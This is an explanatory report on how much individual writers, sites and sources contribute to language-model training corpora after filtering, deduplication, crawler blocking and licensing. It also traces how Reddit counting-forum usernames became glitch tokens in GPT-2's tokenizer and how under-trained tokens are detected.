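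*Power of the Few vs. Wisdom of the Crowd* (Kittur, Chi and colleagues) compared the two measures on more than 58 million revisions of English Wikipedia up to July 2006. It counted the words each editor added or removed by comparing each version of a page with the one before it. During 2005, the share of edits by administrators (experienced users with extra powers) fell from about 30% to 10%, but their share of the words changed stayed at around 30%.

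Users with more than 10,000 edits made nearly 30% of the word changes in the latest data, down from a peak of about 50%. They added 1.81 words for every word they removed, while users with fewer than 100 edits added 0.86. This favours Wales's view that the most active users add much of the content, but it doesn't refute Swartz. The average for occasional users combines people who write good paragraphs with people who delete whole pages, so occasional users could still have written a large amount of lasting text.

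Neither measure shows how many of a person's words survive. If one editor adds a paragraph and another deletes it, both get credit for changing words, although nothing remains. If a vandal blanks the page and a third editor restores it, the third editor appears to have written the whole article. Kittur and colleagues found that leaving out such restorations made little difference to their results. Still, measuring author share would require tracing each word of the version in the corpus back to the person who first wrote it.

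The best-known figure for Wikipedia's content comes from a book by Sorin Matei and Brian Britt, which found that about 1% of editors produced 77% of the content in the site's first ten years, according to Vice's *Nearly All of Wikipedia Is Written By Just 1 Percent*. Vice took 1% of the 132,000 editors active in a month and concluded that about 1,300 people now write most of the new articles. But Matei told Vice that about 40% of the top 1% drop out roughly every five weeks, so far more people must have belonged to that group over the years than belong to it in any one month.

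A small group also does much of the work of running the site. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues, 2026), which covers almost 25 years of English Wikipedia, found that a shrinking core of editors does a growing share of the work in governance areas, such as policy pages. These editors could affect which text survives without writing much of it.

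### Authors in the training collections

Google used BookCorpus to train BERT, and OpenAI used it to train its early GPT models. Researchers at the University of Toronto and MIT built the collection from free books of more than 20,000 words on Smashwords, a site for self-published e-books. They reported 11,038 books, but Bandy and Vincent (2021), in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, found only 7,185 after removing duplicates.

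Since BookCorpus has no structured list of authors, Bandy and Vincent collected the listings of 411,826 books on Smashwords in 2021. Of these, 65,556 were free, and 29,272 authors wrote them. The 10% of authors with the most words wrote 59% of the words in the free books. The 10% with the most books wrote 43% of the books.

BookCorpus was estimated to have about 3,490 authors, based on the ratio of authors to free books. That calculation mistakenly used 7,815 books instead of 7,185, and the corrected estimate is about 3,210. If the top 10% of those authors also wrote 59% of the words, about 320 people wrote most of BookCorpus, averaging 0.18% each.

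That 59% may not apply to BookCorpus. The free books on Smashwords in 2021 averaged 27,000 words, while the reported totals for BookCorpus imply an average of 89,000. BookCorpus left out short books, and some authors may have written only short books. The figure for BookCorpus could be higher or lower than 59%, because removing those authors would also change who belongs to the top 10%.

Authorship of scholarly books is much less concentrated. *SMAuC* (2022), a collection for studying scientific authorship, has 973,100 monographs by 795,000 authors. About 92% of the authors have only one, and the other 8% wrote about a quarter of the monographs. This suggests that concentration is lower where each work takes a lot of effort, although the collection isn't a training corpus and its monographs may differ greatly in length.

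Another collection with identifiable people is the archive of emails from the energy company Enron, which US authorities made public after investigating the company. The messages are in the Pile, a corpus that the research group EleutherAI assembled from 22 collections. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) gives the emails' size as 0.88 GiB. The corpus includes them twice, so they make up 0.14% of it.

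The Enron emails in the Pile come from the mailboxes of about 150 people, mostly senior managers, according to the Library of Congress's record of the *Enron email dataset*. If those people had written every email in their mailboxes, each would have supplied 0.0009% of the Pile on average. But Klimt and Yang's *Introducing the Enron Corpus* analyzed 158 mailboxes and found that a few held a large number of the messages.

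But the mailbox owners did not write everything in their accounts, which included received as well as sent mail (*Vertex Nomination via Content and Context*, 2012). Klimt and Yang found 1,124 almost identical messages in the deleted items of Enron's chairman, Kenneth Lay. They came from a mass mailing with a subject line demanding that Lay donate the proceeds of Enron stock sales.

The Pile probably contains many of the Enron emails more than twice. Klimt and Yang cut the emails from 619,446 to 200,399 by removing computer-generated folders and folders full of duplicates. Dividing the size of the Pile's Enron collection by its average message length gives about 518,000 messages, so the collection was probably built from a version that still had many of the duplicates.

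A very long document need not have a prolific author either. The longest document in the Pile is the *International Encyclopedia of the Social & Behavioral Sciences*, at 28,121,329 tokens. One copy makes up about 0.01% of the corpus, based on the total Elazar and colleagues report. Many specialists wrote the encyclopedia, though counting tokens by document would make it look like a dominant contributor.

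### Accounts and people

All these studies count accounts or names, and neither always corresponds to one person. Machado and colleagues found Reddit accounts with around 10 million comments a month, or about four every second, which is more than any human could write. On Wikipedia, bots make about 15% of all contributions, according to earlier research cited by Reeves and colleagues. Bots made 9% of the edits in the data for *Teams without teams* before the researchers removed them.

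Removing bots makes sense when estimating how much people write, but not when describing what a model trains on, since that includes any bot text left in the corpus. A bot that posts the same notice a million times can dominate a site's comment count, even though one programmer wrote the notice once.

People with several accounts have the opposite effect. If someone writes 2% of a site's text under each of five names, the five accounts add $5 \times 0.02^2 = 0.002$ to the sum of squares, while one account with 10% would add 0.01. Counting accounts instead of people therefore understates that person's contribution by a factor of five. Writers who use pseudonyms for different genres cause the same problem in collections of books.

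Ghostwriting can make concentration look higher or lower than it is. A politician's name may appear on speeches by several aides, or one ghostwriter may have written the memoirs of ten celebrities. Bandy and Vincent also describe "super-authors" on Smashwords, with thousands of books according to one part of their paper and hundreds according to another. A thousand books of average length would contain 27 million words. One person could conceivably write that much in a lifetime, but the listings don't show whether such an account belongs to one person, a publisher or a team.

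### From a share of a site to a share of a corpus

A group's share of a corpus is its share of a site's text multiplied by the site's share of the corpus. If a site supplies 0.2% of the corpus's tokens and 1% of the site's users wrote half of them, those users supply 0.1% of the corpus. If the site has a million users, the group has 10,000 members, who each supply 0.00001% of the corpus on average.

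The same calculation gives rough figures for real collections. The Pile also includes BookCorpus2, an expanded version of BookCorpus. The table assumes that the 77% figure for Wikipedia and the 59% figure for Smashwords apply to the text in each corpus. For Enron, it counts everyone who wrote any of the emails.

| Writers | Collection's share of corpus | Writers' share of collection | Writers' share of corpus |
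|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of Wikipedia editors, in Olmo 3 | 0.04% | 77% | 0.03% |
| Top 1% of Wikipedia editors, in the Pile | 1.53% | 77% | 1.2% |
| Top 10% of BookCorpus2 authors, in the Pile | 0.75% | 59% | 0.44% |
| Everyone who wrote the Enron emails, in the Pile | 0.14% | 100% | 0.14% |

The Olmo 3 figure covers only the separate Wikipedia collection, not any copies of its articles among the crawled pages. In the Pile, Wikipedia's share is larger partly because the developers included it three times.

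Contributing 1.2% of the Pile is substantial for 1% of Wikipedia's editors, but that group is large. Medical articles alone have had 1.95 million editors, so 1% of all English Wikipedia editors would be at least 19,000 accounts. On average, each would have supplied less than 0.0001% of the Pile.

How much could one extremely prolific person supply? Someone who published a million words a year, or about 2,700 a day, for 30 years would produce 30 million words. At roughly four tokens for every three English words, that is 40 million tokens, well above the length of the encyclopedia in the Pile. If every word entered the corpus once, the writer's share would be:

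| Corpus | Tokens | Writer's share |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 156 billion | 0.026% |
| The Pile | 286 billion | 0.014% |
| Olmo 3's pretraining mix | 5.93 trillion | 0.0007% |
| A corpus of 15 trillion tokens | 15 trillion | 0.0003% |

In C4, this person's website would have ranked among the 40 largest. Corpora have since grown about a hundredfold, without a matching increase in how much one person can write. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the same work would make up less than three millionths of the text, and it would take 3,750 such writers to supply 1%. Someone who wrote ten times as fast would supply less than 0.003%.

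These limits apply to the corpus as a whole. Forty million tokens could be a large part of the text on a narrow subject, and one editor may have written most of the articles in a small-language Wikipedia.

The calculation also assumes that an author's words appear only once, but other people quote and reprint famous authors, often on sites those authors have no connection to. A 100,000-word book is about 133,000 tokens. If a thousand websites carried the full text and the developers kept every copy, the book would supply 133 million tokens, more than three times as many as the writer who published a million words a year for 30 years.

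## How filtering, copying and repetition change each source's share

Developers rarely train a model on a raw crawl. They delete most of the text, remove extra copies of what remains, and train on some collections several times. A source that supplies 1% of a crawl may therefore supply 5% of the training data or none of it.

### Repetition

Suppose source $i$ has $t_i$ tokens in the finished corpus and the model trains on them $r_i$ times, or in $r_i$ passes. The source's training share is

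$$w_i = \frac{t_i r_i}{\sum_j t_j r_j}.$$

If every source gets one pass, each source's share of training equals its share of the tokens. If a source with 1% of the tokens gets four passes and everything else gets one, its training share is $4/(99+4)$, or about 3.9%. The share is below 4% because the repeats also increase the total. Ten passes would raise it to 9.2%, and 99 passes would raise it to half.

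*Mimir* (Schneider-Kamp, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model of the same name for English and Danish. Its developers trained it on 161 datasets of instructions, worked mathematics problems and similar exercises instead of ordinary crawled pages. The mix has 70.5 billion tokens, counting repeats. Ten of the datasets supply 66.5% of those tokens, and the effective number of datasets is about 15.

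One of the ten is Lærebogen, a Danish collection of instructions and answers. It has 2.08 billion tokens, but four passes bring its total in the mix to 8.32 billion. Compared with a single pass, this raises its share of the mix from 3.2% to 11.8% and its share of the Danish-only tokens from about 19% to about 48%.

Repetition explains little of the overall concentration, though. The developers also doubled one other dataset in the top ten. If we undo both repeats, the same ten datasets still supply about 62% of the tokens, so the concentration mostly reflects how large those datasets are. The largest combines 107 smaller collections, and counting those separately would make the corpus look less concentrated. Many passes don't guarantee a high share either, since the most heavily repeated dataset gets 20 passes and supplies 0.0009% of the tokens.

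A source can also enter a corpus by several routes. *BloombergGPT* (2023) describes a finance model whose training data included the Pile and C4, both of which contain old copies of Wikipedia. The developers also added a newer copy, which made up 3.35% of the training data. Wikipedia's total share was higher, because that figure leaves out the older copies.

### Duplicates

An extra copy of a text has the same effect as an extra pass over it. Elazar and colleagues looked for copies by computing a short code, called a hash, from the text of each document and finding documents with the same code. More than 60% of the documents in the Pile had at least one exact duplicate, as did about 50% of those in RedPajama. C4 had no exact duplicates because its developers had removed them.

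These percentages count every copy, including the one a developer would keep. The Pile's 139 million duplicated documents contain 64.6 million different texts, so keeping one copy of each would remove about 74 million documents, or 35% of the corpus. These texts appear about twice each on average, as one would expect since the Pile's developers deliberately repeated some collections.

The most frequent duplicates have little to do with popular writers. In OSCAR, a notice telling visitors to register before logging in appears 1.8 million times. RedPajama has nearly 214,000 copies of an almost empty entry from an index of plant names.

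Deduplication removes these copies, which reduces the share of widely copied text. A 100,000-word book that appears on a thousand websites would make up about 0.09% of a corpus the size of C4 if every copy were included, and about 0.00009% if only one were. Authors whose work nobody has copied keep all their tokens, so their share rises slightly.

Deduplication can also change which website seems to have supplied a text. If two hundred newspapers publish the same news-agency report and the developers keep one copy, anyone counting text by domain will attribute the whole report to one newspaper. The choice of newspaper may depend only on the order in which the program processed the pages.

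Exact matching misses copies with small changes. C4, for example, still has clusters of pages that a phone-number lookup site generated from a template. To catch such pages, developers can compare the short word sequences in two documents. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of all five-word sequences in each, their overlap is

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Suppose one newspaper prints a 500-word agency report unchanged and another adds 100 words of its own at the end. If no five-word sequence repeats within either version, the two share 496 of 596 distinct sequences, an overlap of 83%. If the second newspaper had added 300 words, the overlap would be 62%, and a deduplication program with an 80% threshold would keep both versions. The program would also miss a page of a novel quoted in a long essay, so a much-quoted author keeps some of the extra share that comes from being quoted,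 even after deduplication.

The effect of deduplication also depends on whether developers compare pages within each crawl or across crawls. If they deduplicate each monthly crawl separately and then combine twenty crawls, a page that appears in all of them will still appear twenty times in the combined data. This repetition can increase concentration, and it also makes models more likely to memorise the repeated text.

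### What quality filters select

*Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (Mansour and Heckel, 2024) describes the usual steps for turning a web crawl into a corpus. Developers extract the readable text, apply simple rules, remove duplicates, and sometimes use a machine-learning classifier to choose the best documents. The rules might delete pages that are very short, in the wrong language or full of curly brackets, which indicate computer code.

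In one experiment, Wettig and colleagues used filtering rules and deduplication to cut 1.6 trillion tokens of crawled text to 200 billion. They then used classifiers to pick 29 billion of those for training.

A filter changes a source's share only if it keeps a different fraction of that source's tokens than of the rest. If it keeps a fraction $k$ of all the tokens and a fraction $k_i$ of those from source $i$, the source's share is multiplied by $k_i/k$. In this experiment the last step kept 14.5% of the tokens, so a website whose pages were all kept would have had its share multiplied by 6.9.

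Even at the maximum, a single writer's share is small. Willison's blog made up 0.00012% of C4, and a sevenfold increase would bring it to about 0.0008%. A filter has much more effect on whole categories of writing, because it can raise or lower the shares of thousands of similar sites together.

Such a classifier needs examples of good text, and different developers have used very different ones. For GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI scored crawled pages by how closely they resembled collections it already considered good. One was WebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to, so Reddit users had in effect chosen those examples. According to Dodge and colleagues, filtering reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes, or about 400 billion tokens. OpenAI then made this filtered crawl 60% of GPT-3's training mix and an expanded version of WebText 22%, so links on Reddit influenced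 both.

The classifier used to filter DCLM, a more recent corpus, relies on words and pairs of words. Its developers trained it to recognize text similar to a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. A language model therefore wrote much of the text they used as the standard for judging web pages written by people.

FineWeb-Edu's developers selected educational text from FineWeb, a cleaned English corpus from Common Crawl. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) explains that the developers had a language model rate half a million passages for educational quality. They then trained a smaller model to predict the ratings, applied it to the rest, and kept text that scored at least 3 on a scale from 0 to 5. Only 8% to 10% of FineWeb's tokens score that high. Meta's Llama 3 rated the passages, which people on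 the web had written, following the developers' instructions.

Wettig and colleagues applied both classifiers to the same 200 billion tokens and measured how the mix of topics and formats changed. These are some of the larger categories, as percentages of tokens:

| Category | Before | FineWeb-Edu classifier | DCLM classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Topics* | | | |
| Science and technology | 4.1 | 15.8 | 8.4 |
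| Health | 6.5 | 14.3 | 7.6 |
| Politics | 7.9 | 8.5 | 12.4 |
| Entertainment | 8.1 | 1.6 | 8.8 |
| Sports and fitness | 7.3 | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| *Formats* | | | |
| Personal blogs | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
| Product pages | 11.5 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| News articles | 9.0 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Comment sections | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| Essays and other nonfiction | 6.6 | 13.7 | 11.0 |
| Encyclopedia-style articles | 3.6 | 15.2 | 6.9 |

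Both classifiers increase the share of science and encyclopedia-style articles and reduce the share of product pages and news, but they differ on informal writing. The share of comment sections falls by almost half under the FineWeb-Edu classifier and grows by half under DCLM's, perhaps because a comment thread resembles a conversation. Personal blogs, the largest format before filtering, also lose share under one classifier and gain it under the other.

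Category averages can hide a lot of selection within each category. To test how much, Wettig and colleagues copied each classifier's mix of topics and formats but picked documents at random within each category. They trained small models on the results and compared their average scores on nine tests. The mix alone reproduced 84% of the improvement over unfiltered text for FineWeb-Edu, but only 35% for DCLM. Much of the DCLM classifier's benefit therefore comes from choosing particular documents, so it could keep far more of one blogger's writing than another's even if both write about the same subject.

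Developers can also choose the mix directly to raise test scores. The same researchers trained 512 very small models on random mixes, used the results to predict how any mix would perform, and searched for the best one. For MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, the method raised the share of science and technology from 4.1% to 26.3%. For HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it cut science and technology to 2.3% and raised home and hobbies from 5.9% to 16.5%. A woodworking site could therefore gain or lose most of its share depending on which test the developers care about.

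Less deliberate processing choices also make corpora distinguishable. C4, RefinedWeb and FineWeb all started from Common Crawl and used similar rules and deduplication, but Mansour and Heckel trained a classifier that could tell which of the three a passage came from 74.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Formatting explains part of this. In a test with only C4 and FineWeb, removing line breaks, list markers and similar features lowered the accuracy from 87% to 72%, still well above the 50% expected from guessing. The results suggest that two corpora from the same crawl aren't interchangeable, but they don't show which websites gained or lost share.

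### Do curated corpora favour large publishers?

Publishers have argued that AI companies depend on their work more than its share of the raw crawl suggests. *AI developers favor premium media content for training* (Price, 2024) reports an analysis by George Wukoson and Joey Fortuna, two executives at the media company Ziff Davis. They found that major publishers supplied 0.44% of Common Crawl but 12.04% of OpenWebText2, an open imitation of the expanded WebText. The publishers' share was about 27 times as large in OpenWebText2.

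Both the study and Price's summary come from people with an interest in the result. Wukoson is Ziff Davis's lead AI lawyer, and Price works for Digital Content Next, a publishers' trade body. Axios' *Ziff Davis study says AI firms rely on publisher data* (2024) reports that Ziff Davis had no major licensing deal and wanted the study partly to inform its talks with AI firms. The study also ranks websites by Domain Authority, a measure of prominence used in search-engine marketing. The marketing-software company BuzzStream notes that Moz, which owns the measure, is itself a Ziff Davis business.

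The basic finding is still believable. The datasets are public, so other researchers can check it, and a collection of links from Reddit would naturally contain a lot of news. The Common Crawl figure also looks reasonable next to C4, where washingtonpost.com alone supplied 0.035% of the tokens. But the study counted web addresses rather than tokens. Axios reports that 15 publishers supplied nearly 10% of the addresses in an imitation of the original WebText. Their share of tokens could be higher or lower, depending on the length of their articles.

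If publishers also supplied 12% of the expanded WebText that OpenAI used, their text in that collection would have made up only about 2.6% of GPT-3's training mix. The filtered crawl would have added more publisher text.

Wukoson and Fortuna suggest that newer models also rely disproportionately on publishers, but the evidence from newer filters is mixed. Both classifiers that Wettig and colleagues tested reduced the share of news articles, and DCLM's cut it by more than half. But publishers also produce long reads, profiles and editorials, which belong to the nonfiction category, and that category grew. Together, the two categories rose from 15.6% of the tokens to 20.4% with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and fell to 14.9% with DCLM's. More curation doesn't always mean more text from publishers, though it did in the older datasets because the people who chose the pages often linked to the news.

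### Blocked crawlers

Website owners can also affect the mix through robots.txt, a file that lists which crawlers may fetch which pages. Compliance is voluntary, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite studies in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed it.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti collected robots.txt files from the million most visited websites in September 2025. They found that 10.6% blocked GPTBot, the crawler that gathers OpenAI's training data, and 9.5% blocked Common Crawl's crawler. Among the thousand most visited sites, 25.2% blocked GPTBot. In a separate sample of 3,668 news outlets, 34.2% did. Among the outlets in that sample that the rating site Media Bias/Fact Check considers highly factual, 55.4% blocked GPTBot, compared with 3.7% of those it rates low.

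The sites that remain are therefore less popular on average, and the news outlets among them are less reliable. FineWeb has also shifted in this direction, with the share of tokens from highly factual outlets falling from 0.46% in its 2020 crawl to 0.26% in its 2025 crawl. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not claim that blocking caused the drop, and changes in what Common Crawl fetches or what outlets publish could have contributed.

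They also found that over 20% of the FineWeb-Edu tokens collected before 2024 came from domains that now block Common Crawl from those pages. If a fifth of a corpus disappeared without replacement, each remaining source's share would rise by a quarter, for example from 1% to 1.25%. That is much smaller than the sevenfold increase that a quality filter can produce. The effect would be much greater in subjects where the blocked sites supplied most of the good text. Average educational quality has not fallen. Text that passes the FineWeb-Edu threshold made up 8.3% of FineWeb's tokens before 2022 and 9.7% afterwards.

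When a newspaper blocks a crawler, it stops new visits but doesn't remove its old pages from archives. Developers who combine crawls from many years can still train on articles from before the block. The newspaper's share then shrinks gradually as crawls without it accumulate, and the model's knowledge of that newspaper becomes dated.

Some publishers have also asked Common Crawl to delete their past articles. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* summarizes an investigation by the journalist Alex Reisner, who found that the articles were still in the archive. Common Crawl's public search page showed "no captures" of nytimes.com for every crawl from 2013 to 2022, although most of those crawls contained the newspaper's articles. The page gave similar false results for more than 1,000 other domains. Anyone who used it to check which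 publishers were in the archive would have undercounted them.

Robots.txt rules also have gaps. A site may block GPTBot but admit the separate crawler that fetches pages for people using ChatGPT. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that the site's text could then appear in conversations that OpenAI later trains on. Many site owners restrict crawling only in their terms of service, which crawlers don't read. Earlier research they cite found that these terms restricted crawling of 45% of C4, while robots.txt restricted only 5%.

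### Licences

Licensing can restore one developer's access to a source that other developers still lack. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post, Le Monde, Bild and several other newspapers allowed OpenAI's crawlers but blocked its competitors' crawlers. A newspaper's share may therefore differ between companies' models, even if the companies filter in the same way.

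Licensed text doesn't always enter a training corpus. Axios reported that by late 2024, most news companies making deals had moved away from selling training data, which tended to bring in money only once. They preferred longer agreements that let chatbots use their articles to answer questions about current events.

Licensed text is also a small part of the corpora whose developers disclose it. The German press archive in Soofi S makes up 1.3% of the first training phase. In Mimir, material that two Danish organizations supplied by agreement makes up 0.95%. Mimir's developers turned book descriptions and reviews into summarizing exercises, and encyclopedia articles into questions and answers, then trained on these instead of the original documents. This makes an original author's share hard to define.

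Some developers avoid the dispute by using only text that anyone may reuse. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) is an eight-terabyte collection of public-domain and openly licensed text. An open licence allows anyone to use, change and share a work for any purpose. Requiring one can affect a writer's share more than any quality filter. Copyright applies by default in most countries, so a blogger who never chose a licence would contribute nothing, however good or popular the blog.

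## How Reddit users' names entered the GPT-2 vocabulary

Text outside a model's training data can still affect the model through its tokenizer. Developers build the tokenizer before training the model, usually from a smaller sample of text, and its vocabulary stays fixed during training. The vocabulary of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, contains the usernames of six Reddit users who took part in a counting game. This is the clearest documented case of a few individuals influencing widely used models.

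### Byte-pair encoding

Most language models use a tokenizer based on byte-pair encoding, or BPE. *From Where Words Come* (Chizhov, Bogomolov and Yamshchikov, 2026) describes the procedure. BPE starts with single bytes (roughly, single characters) and merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens into a new token, repeating this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. The tokenizer then splits new text by applying the same merges in the same order.

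Suppose the sample consists of 19 words: "cat" six times, "can" five times, and "kzq", the username of one prolific commenter, eight times. The vocabulary starts with the seven letters in these words. If the developers want 11 tokens, there is room for four merges:

| Merge | Most frequent pair | Occurrences | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c + a | 11 | ca |
| 2 | k + z | 8 | kz |
| 3 | kz + q | 8 | kzq |
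| 4 | ca + t | 6 | cat |

(In the second step, "zq" is as frequent as "kz", but merging it first would also lead to "kzq".)

The username "kzq" now has its own token, while the ordinary word "can" still takes two, "ca" and "n". BPE counts how often a string occurs but not how many people wrote it, so one person writing "kzq" eight times has the same effect as eight people writing it once. The fragment "kz" also stays in the vocabulary, even though it occurs in the sample only as part of "kzq".

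Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, simplify this process to a threshold: a string becomes a token if it occurs at least $\theta$ times in the sample. If one source contains the string $f$ times and all the others contain it $b$ times, that source makes the difference when

$$b < \theta \le b + f.$$

Common words pass the threshold no matter which sources the developers include. For an unusual username, $b$ is close to zero, so whether it gets a token can depend on a single source. Real BPE is more complicated because each merge changes the counts of other pairs and strings compete for a limited number of places in the vocabulary.

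### The counting forum

Members of the Reddit forum r/counting count upwards together, with each comment giving the next number. According to Willison, the user davidjl123 ranks first on the forum's old leaderboard, with 163,477 posts. That is extreme even for Reddit, where a fifth of commenters write most of the comments. Other names on the leaderboard include SolidGoldMagikarp, TheNitromeFan, RandomRedditorWithNo, Smartstocks and Adinida.

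GPT-2's 50,257 tokens include " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and " davidjl". Each begins with a space, as do the tokens for most words in this vocabulary. Willison says only that " davidjl" "might refer to" the user davidjl123, but a coincidence is unlikely because the vocabulary also contains other counters' names. The token would lack the digits because the tokenizer separates letters from digits before it merges anything.

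GPT-2's token numbers follow the order of the merges. " TheNitrome" is number 42,089 and " TheNitromeFan" is number 42,090, so they entered the vocabulary one after the other, like "kz" and "kzq" in the example. This suggests the shorter string rarely appeared in the sample without "Fan".

The counters didn't need to supply much text to have this effect. Each of davidjl123's 163,477 posts would repeat the username, but at about five tokens per post, including the name, together they would make up only about 0.0005% of a corpus the size of C4.

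### What the models did with the names

In January 2023, two researchers were grouping the tokens of GPT models by their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside a model. They kept finding strange strings near the centres of the groups, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan". Many of these strings had embeddings close to the average of all the embeddings.

The researchers then prompted a version of GPT-3 to repeat the strings, and it often failed. It replaced " SolidGoldMagikarp" with "distribute". For other strings, it replied that it hadn't heard, spelled out unrelated words or insulted the user. Some replies varied between attempts, even with settings that should have made them identical.

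ChatGPT stopped showing the problem in mid-February, apparently because OpenAI had patched it. But in June 2023, Willison reported that GPT-4 was reading " davidjl" as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL".

Strings like these became known as glitch tokens. The researchers' list grew to about 140, most of them unrelated to the counting forum. Those included two Bitcoin developers' usernames, code from online shops, and terms from the video game Kerbal Space Program and a Japanese mobile game.

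### The leading explanation

The usual explanation is that the names were common in the text OpenAI used to build the tokenizer but rare or absent in the text it used to train the models. A model learns to interpret a token from the passages that contain it. If there are hardly any, the token's embedding carries little useful information, and the model may ignore the token or confuse it with another.

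The tokens, the post counts and the odd replies have been observed, but how the names got into the tokenizer can only be inferred, because OpenAI hasn't published the sample it used. The most likely source is pages from the forum, which show a username beside every comment. But several of the names also appear in the public code of a program that updated the forum's leaderboard, so the sample could have included them as code. In that case, the number of copies of the leaderboard would matter more than the number of posts.

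There is better evidence that glitch tokens were rare in the training text. A later catalogue lists how many of the 20,610 files in OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's training data, contained each token. Most known glitch tokens were rare. "EStream" appeared in no files and "catentry" in four. These counts are still indirect evidence about GPT-2's training data, since OpenWebText only imitates it.

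Rarity doesn't explain every case. The punctuation token ".[" also behaved oddly, although it appeared in 20,604 of the files. The catalogue's compiler suggests that models learn to ignore even common tokens if they don't help predict the surrounding words. The compiler also doubts that OpenAI deliberately removed most of the strings from the training data.

### Detecting under-trained tokens

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed an automatic way to find "under-trained tokens", which appeared rarely or never in a model's training data. They first exclude tokens that the tokenizer can never produce from ordinary text. They identify these tokens by converting each token to text, tokenizing that text and checking whether the same token comes back.

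Land and Bartolo then look for unusual embeddings. For the many models that have separate embeddings for reading and predicting tokens, they measure the length of the embedding used for reading. Training often includes weight decay, which shrinks a model's numbers slightly at each step. If a token never appears in the training data, nothing counteracts the shrinkage and its embedding approaches zero.

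Other models use the same embeddings for both purposes. For those, Land and Bartolo average the embeddings of tokens they already know to be unused. If $u$ is this average and $e_i$ is the embedding of token $i$, the distance between them is

$$d_i = 1 - \frac{e_i \cdot u}{\lVert e_i\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert}.$$

A small distance means that the token resembles the unused ones.

Finally, they take the most suspicious 2% of tokens and give the model prompts that should make it repeat each one. They count a token as under-trained if its probability stays below 1% in every prompt.

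Land and Bartolo checked the method on OLMo v1.7, a predecessor of Olmo 3, because they could get counts of how often each token appeared in its training data. The embedding measures closely followed these counts. When they tested nearly the whole vocabulary, more than 90% of the tokens that failed were among the 2% ranked most suspicious.

Every model they examined had some under-trained tokens, typically between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary. Comparing models that share a tokenizer provides a useful test of the leading explanation:

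| Model | Tokenizer | Confirmed under-trained | Tokens tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 | 67 | 999 |
| GPT-J | GPT-2 | 200 | 999 |
| Phi-2 | GPT-2 | 103 | 999 |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX | 10 | 993 |
| Pythia 6.7B | GPT-NeoX | 14 | 993 |
| OLMo v1.7 | GPT-NeoX | 178 | 993 |

GPT-NeoX has very few under-trained tokens, and its developers used the Pile both to build the tokenizer and to train the model. Pythia, also trained on the Pile, has almost as few. OLMo uses the same tokenizer with different training data and has many more. GPT-J and Phi-2 use GPT-2's tokenizer and have more under-trained tokens than GPT-2. Other differences between the models could affect the counts, but the pattern is what one would expect if a mismatch between the tokenizer's data and the model's training data causes under-trained tokens.

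Land and Bartolo confirmed " SolidGoldMagikarp", the most famous glitch token, as under-trained in GPT-J and Phi-2, but not in GPT-2. In GPT-2 they confirmed fragments of two other counters' names, " TheNitrome" and " RandomRedditor". SolidGoldMagikarp's name may have appeared more often in GPT-2's training data, or the token may have narrowly missed their strict threshold.

### Single sources in other tokenizers

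One document can be enough to put a string into a vocabulary. Researchers can trace odd tokens directly to their sources in StarCoder2, a family of models for writing code, because its developers published the text they used to build the tokenizer. Land and Bartolo traced several long tokens to one document that demonstrates very long variable names in Java. Another token, "Ostschwizertütsch", came from a single file of solutions to a word game, which sorted the words by Swiss German dialect.

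Chizhov and colleagues found the same problem when they built a new tokenizer from 36,052 code files. Its first 5,000 merges included "PHPFHIR" and "chordie", each from a single repository (a project's collection of code). They then changed the rule for choosing the next merge. Ordinary BPE picks the pair with the highest frequency $F$, while their most successful version picks the pair with the highest value of

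$$F \cdot \log R \cdot L,$$

where $R$ is the number of repositories that contain the pair and $L$ is the number of programming languages. If only one repository contains a pair, $\log R$ is zero, so the pair gets no priority however often it occurs. The same rule with authors in place of repositories would give "kzq" in the earlier example a score of zero.

In small models that Chizhov and colleagues trained for the comparison, the change cut the number of confirmed under-trained tokens from 640 to 44, out of 646 tested. It also slightly reduced the number of tokens needed to represent unfamiliar code. The researchers suggest using documents or books as the sources for ordinary prose, but haven't tested this.

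The problem also occurs in tokenizers for human languages. *MUTANT* (2025) compares two tokenizers for Indian languages that share the first 90% of their vocabulary. The one that filled the last 10% using ordinary BPE had far more potential glitch tokens than the one that filled it with sequences of several words. This fits the threshold account, since the last merges in BPE involve the rarest strings.

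*gpt-oss*, OpenAI's documentation for models released in 2025, describes a tokenizer with 201,088 tokens that extends the one used for GPT-4o. Its vocabulary includes many Chinese phrases from gambling and adult websites, as well as former default usernames from the Japanese message board 2channel. Unlike the Reddit names, these default names were each shared by many anonymous people, so a username in a vocabulary is not always evidence of one prolific writer.

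*Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) treats the Chinese phrases as evidence of spam in the training data. The GPT-2 case calls for caution because a string can be common in the tokenizer's sample but rare in the model's training text. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* reports a more direct test, in which GPT-5 could explain some of the phrases but not others. The phrases it could explain were probably in its training data. The analysis also found about 936 gpt-oss tokens with very short embeddings, but nearly all were reserved tokens or single bytes, not phrases or usernames.

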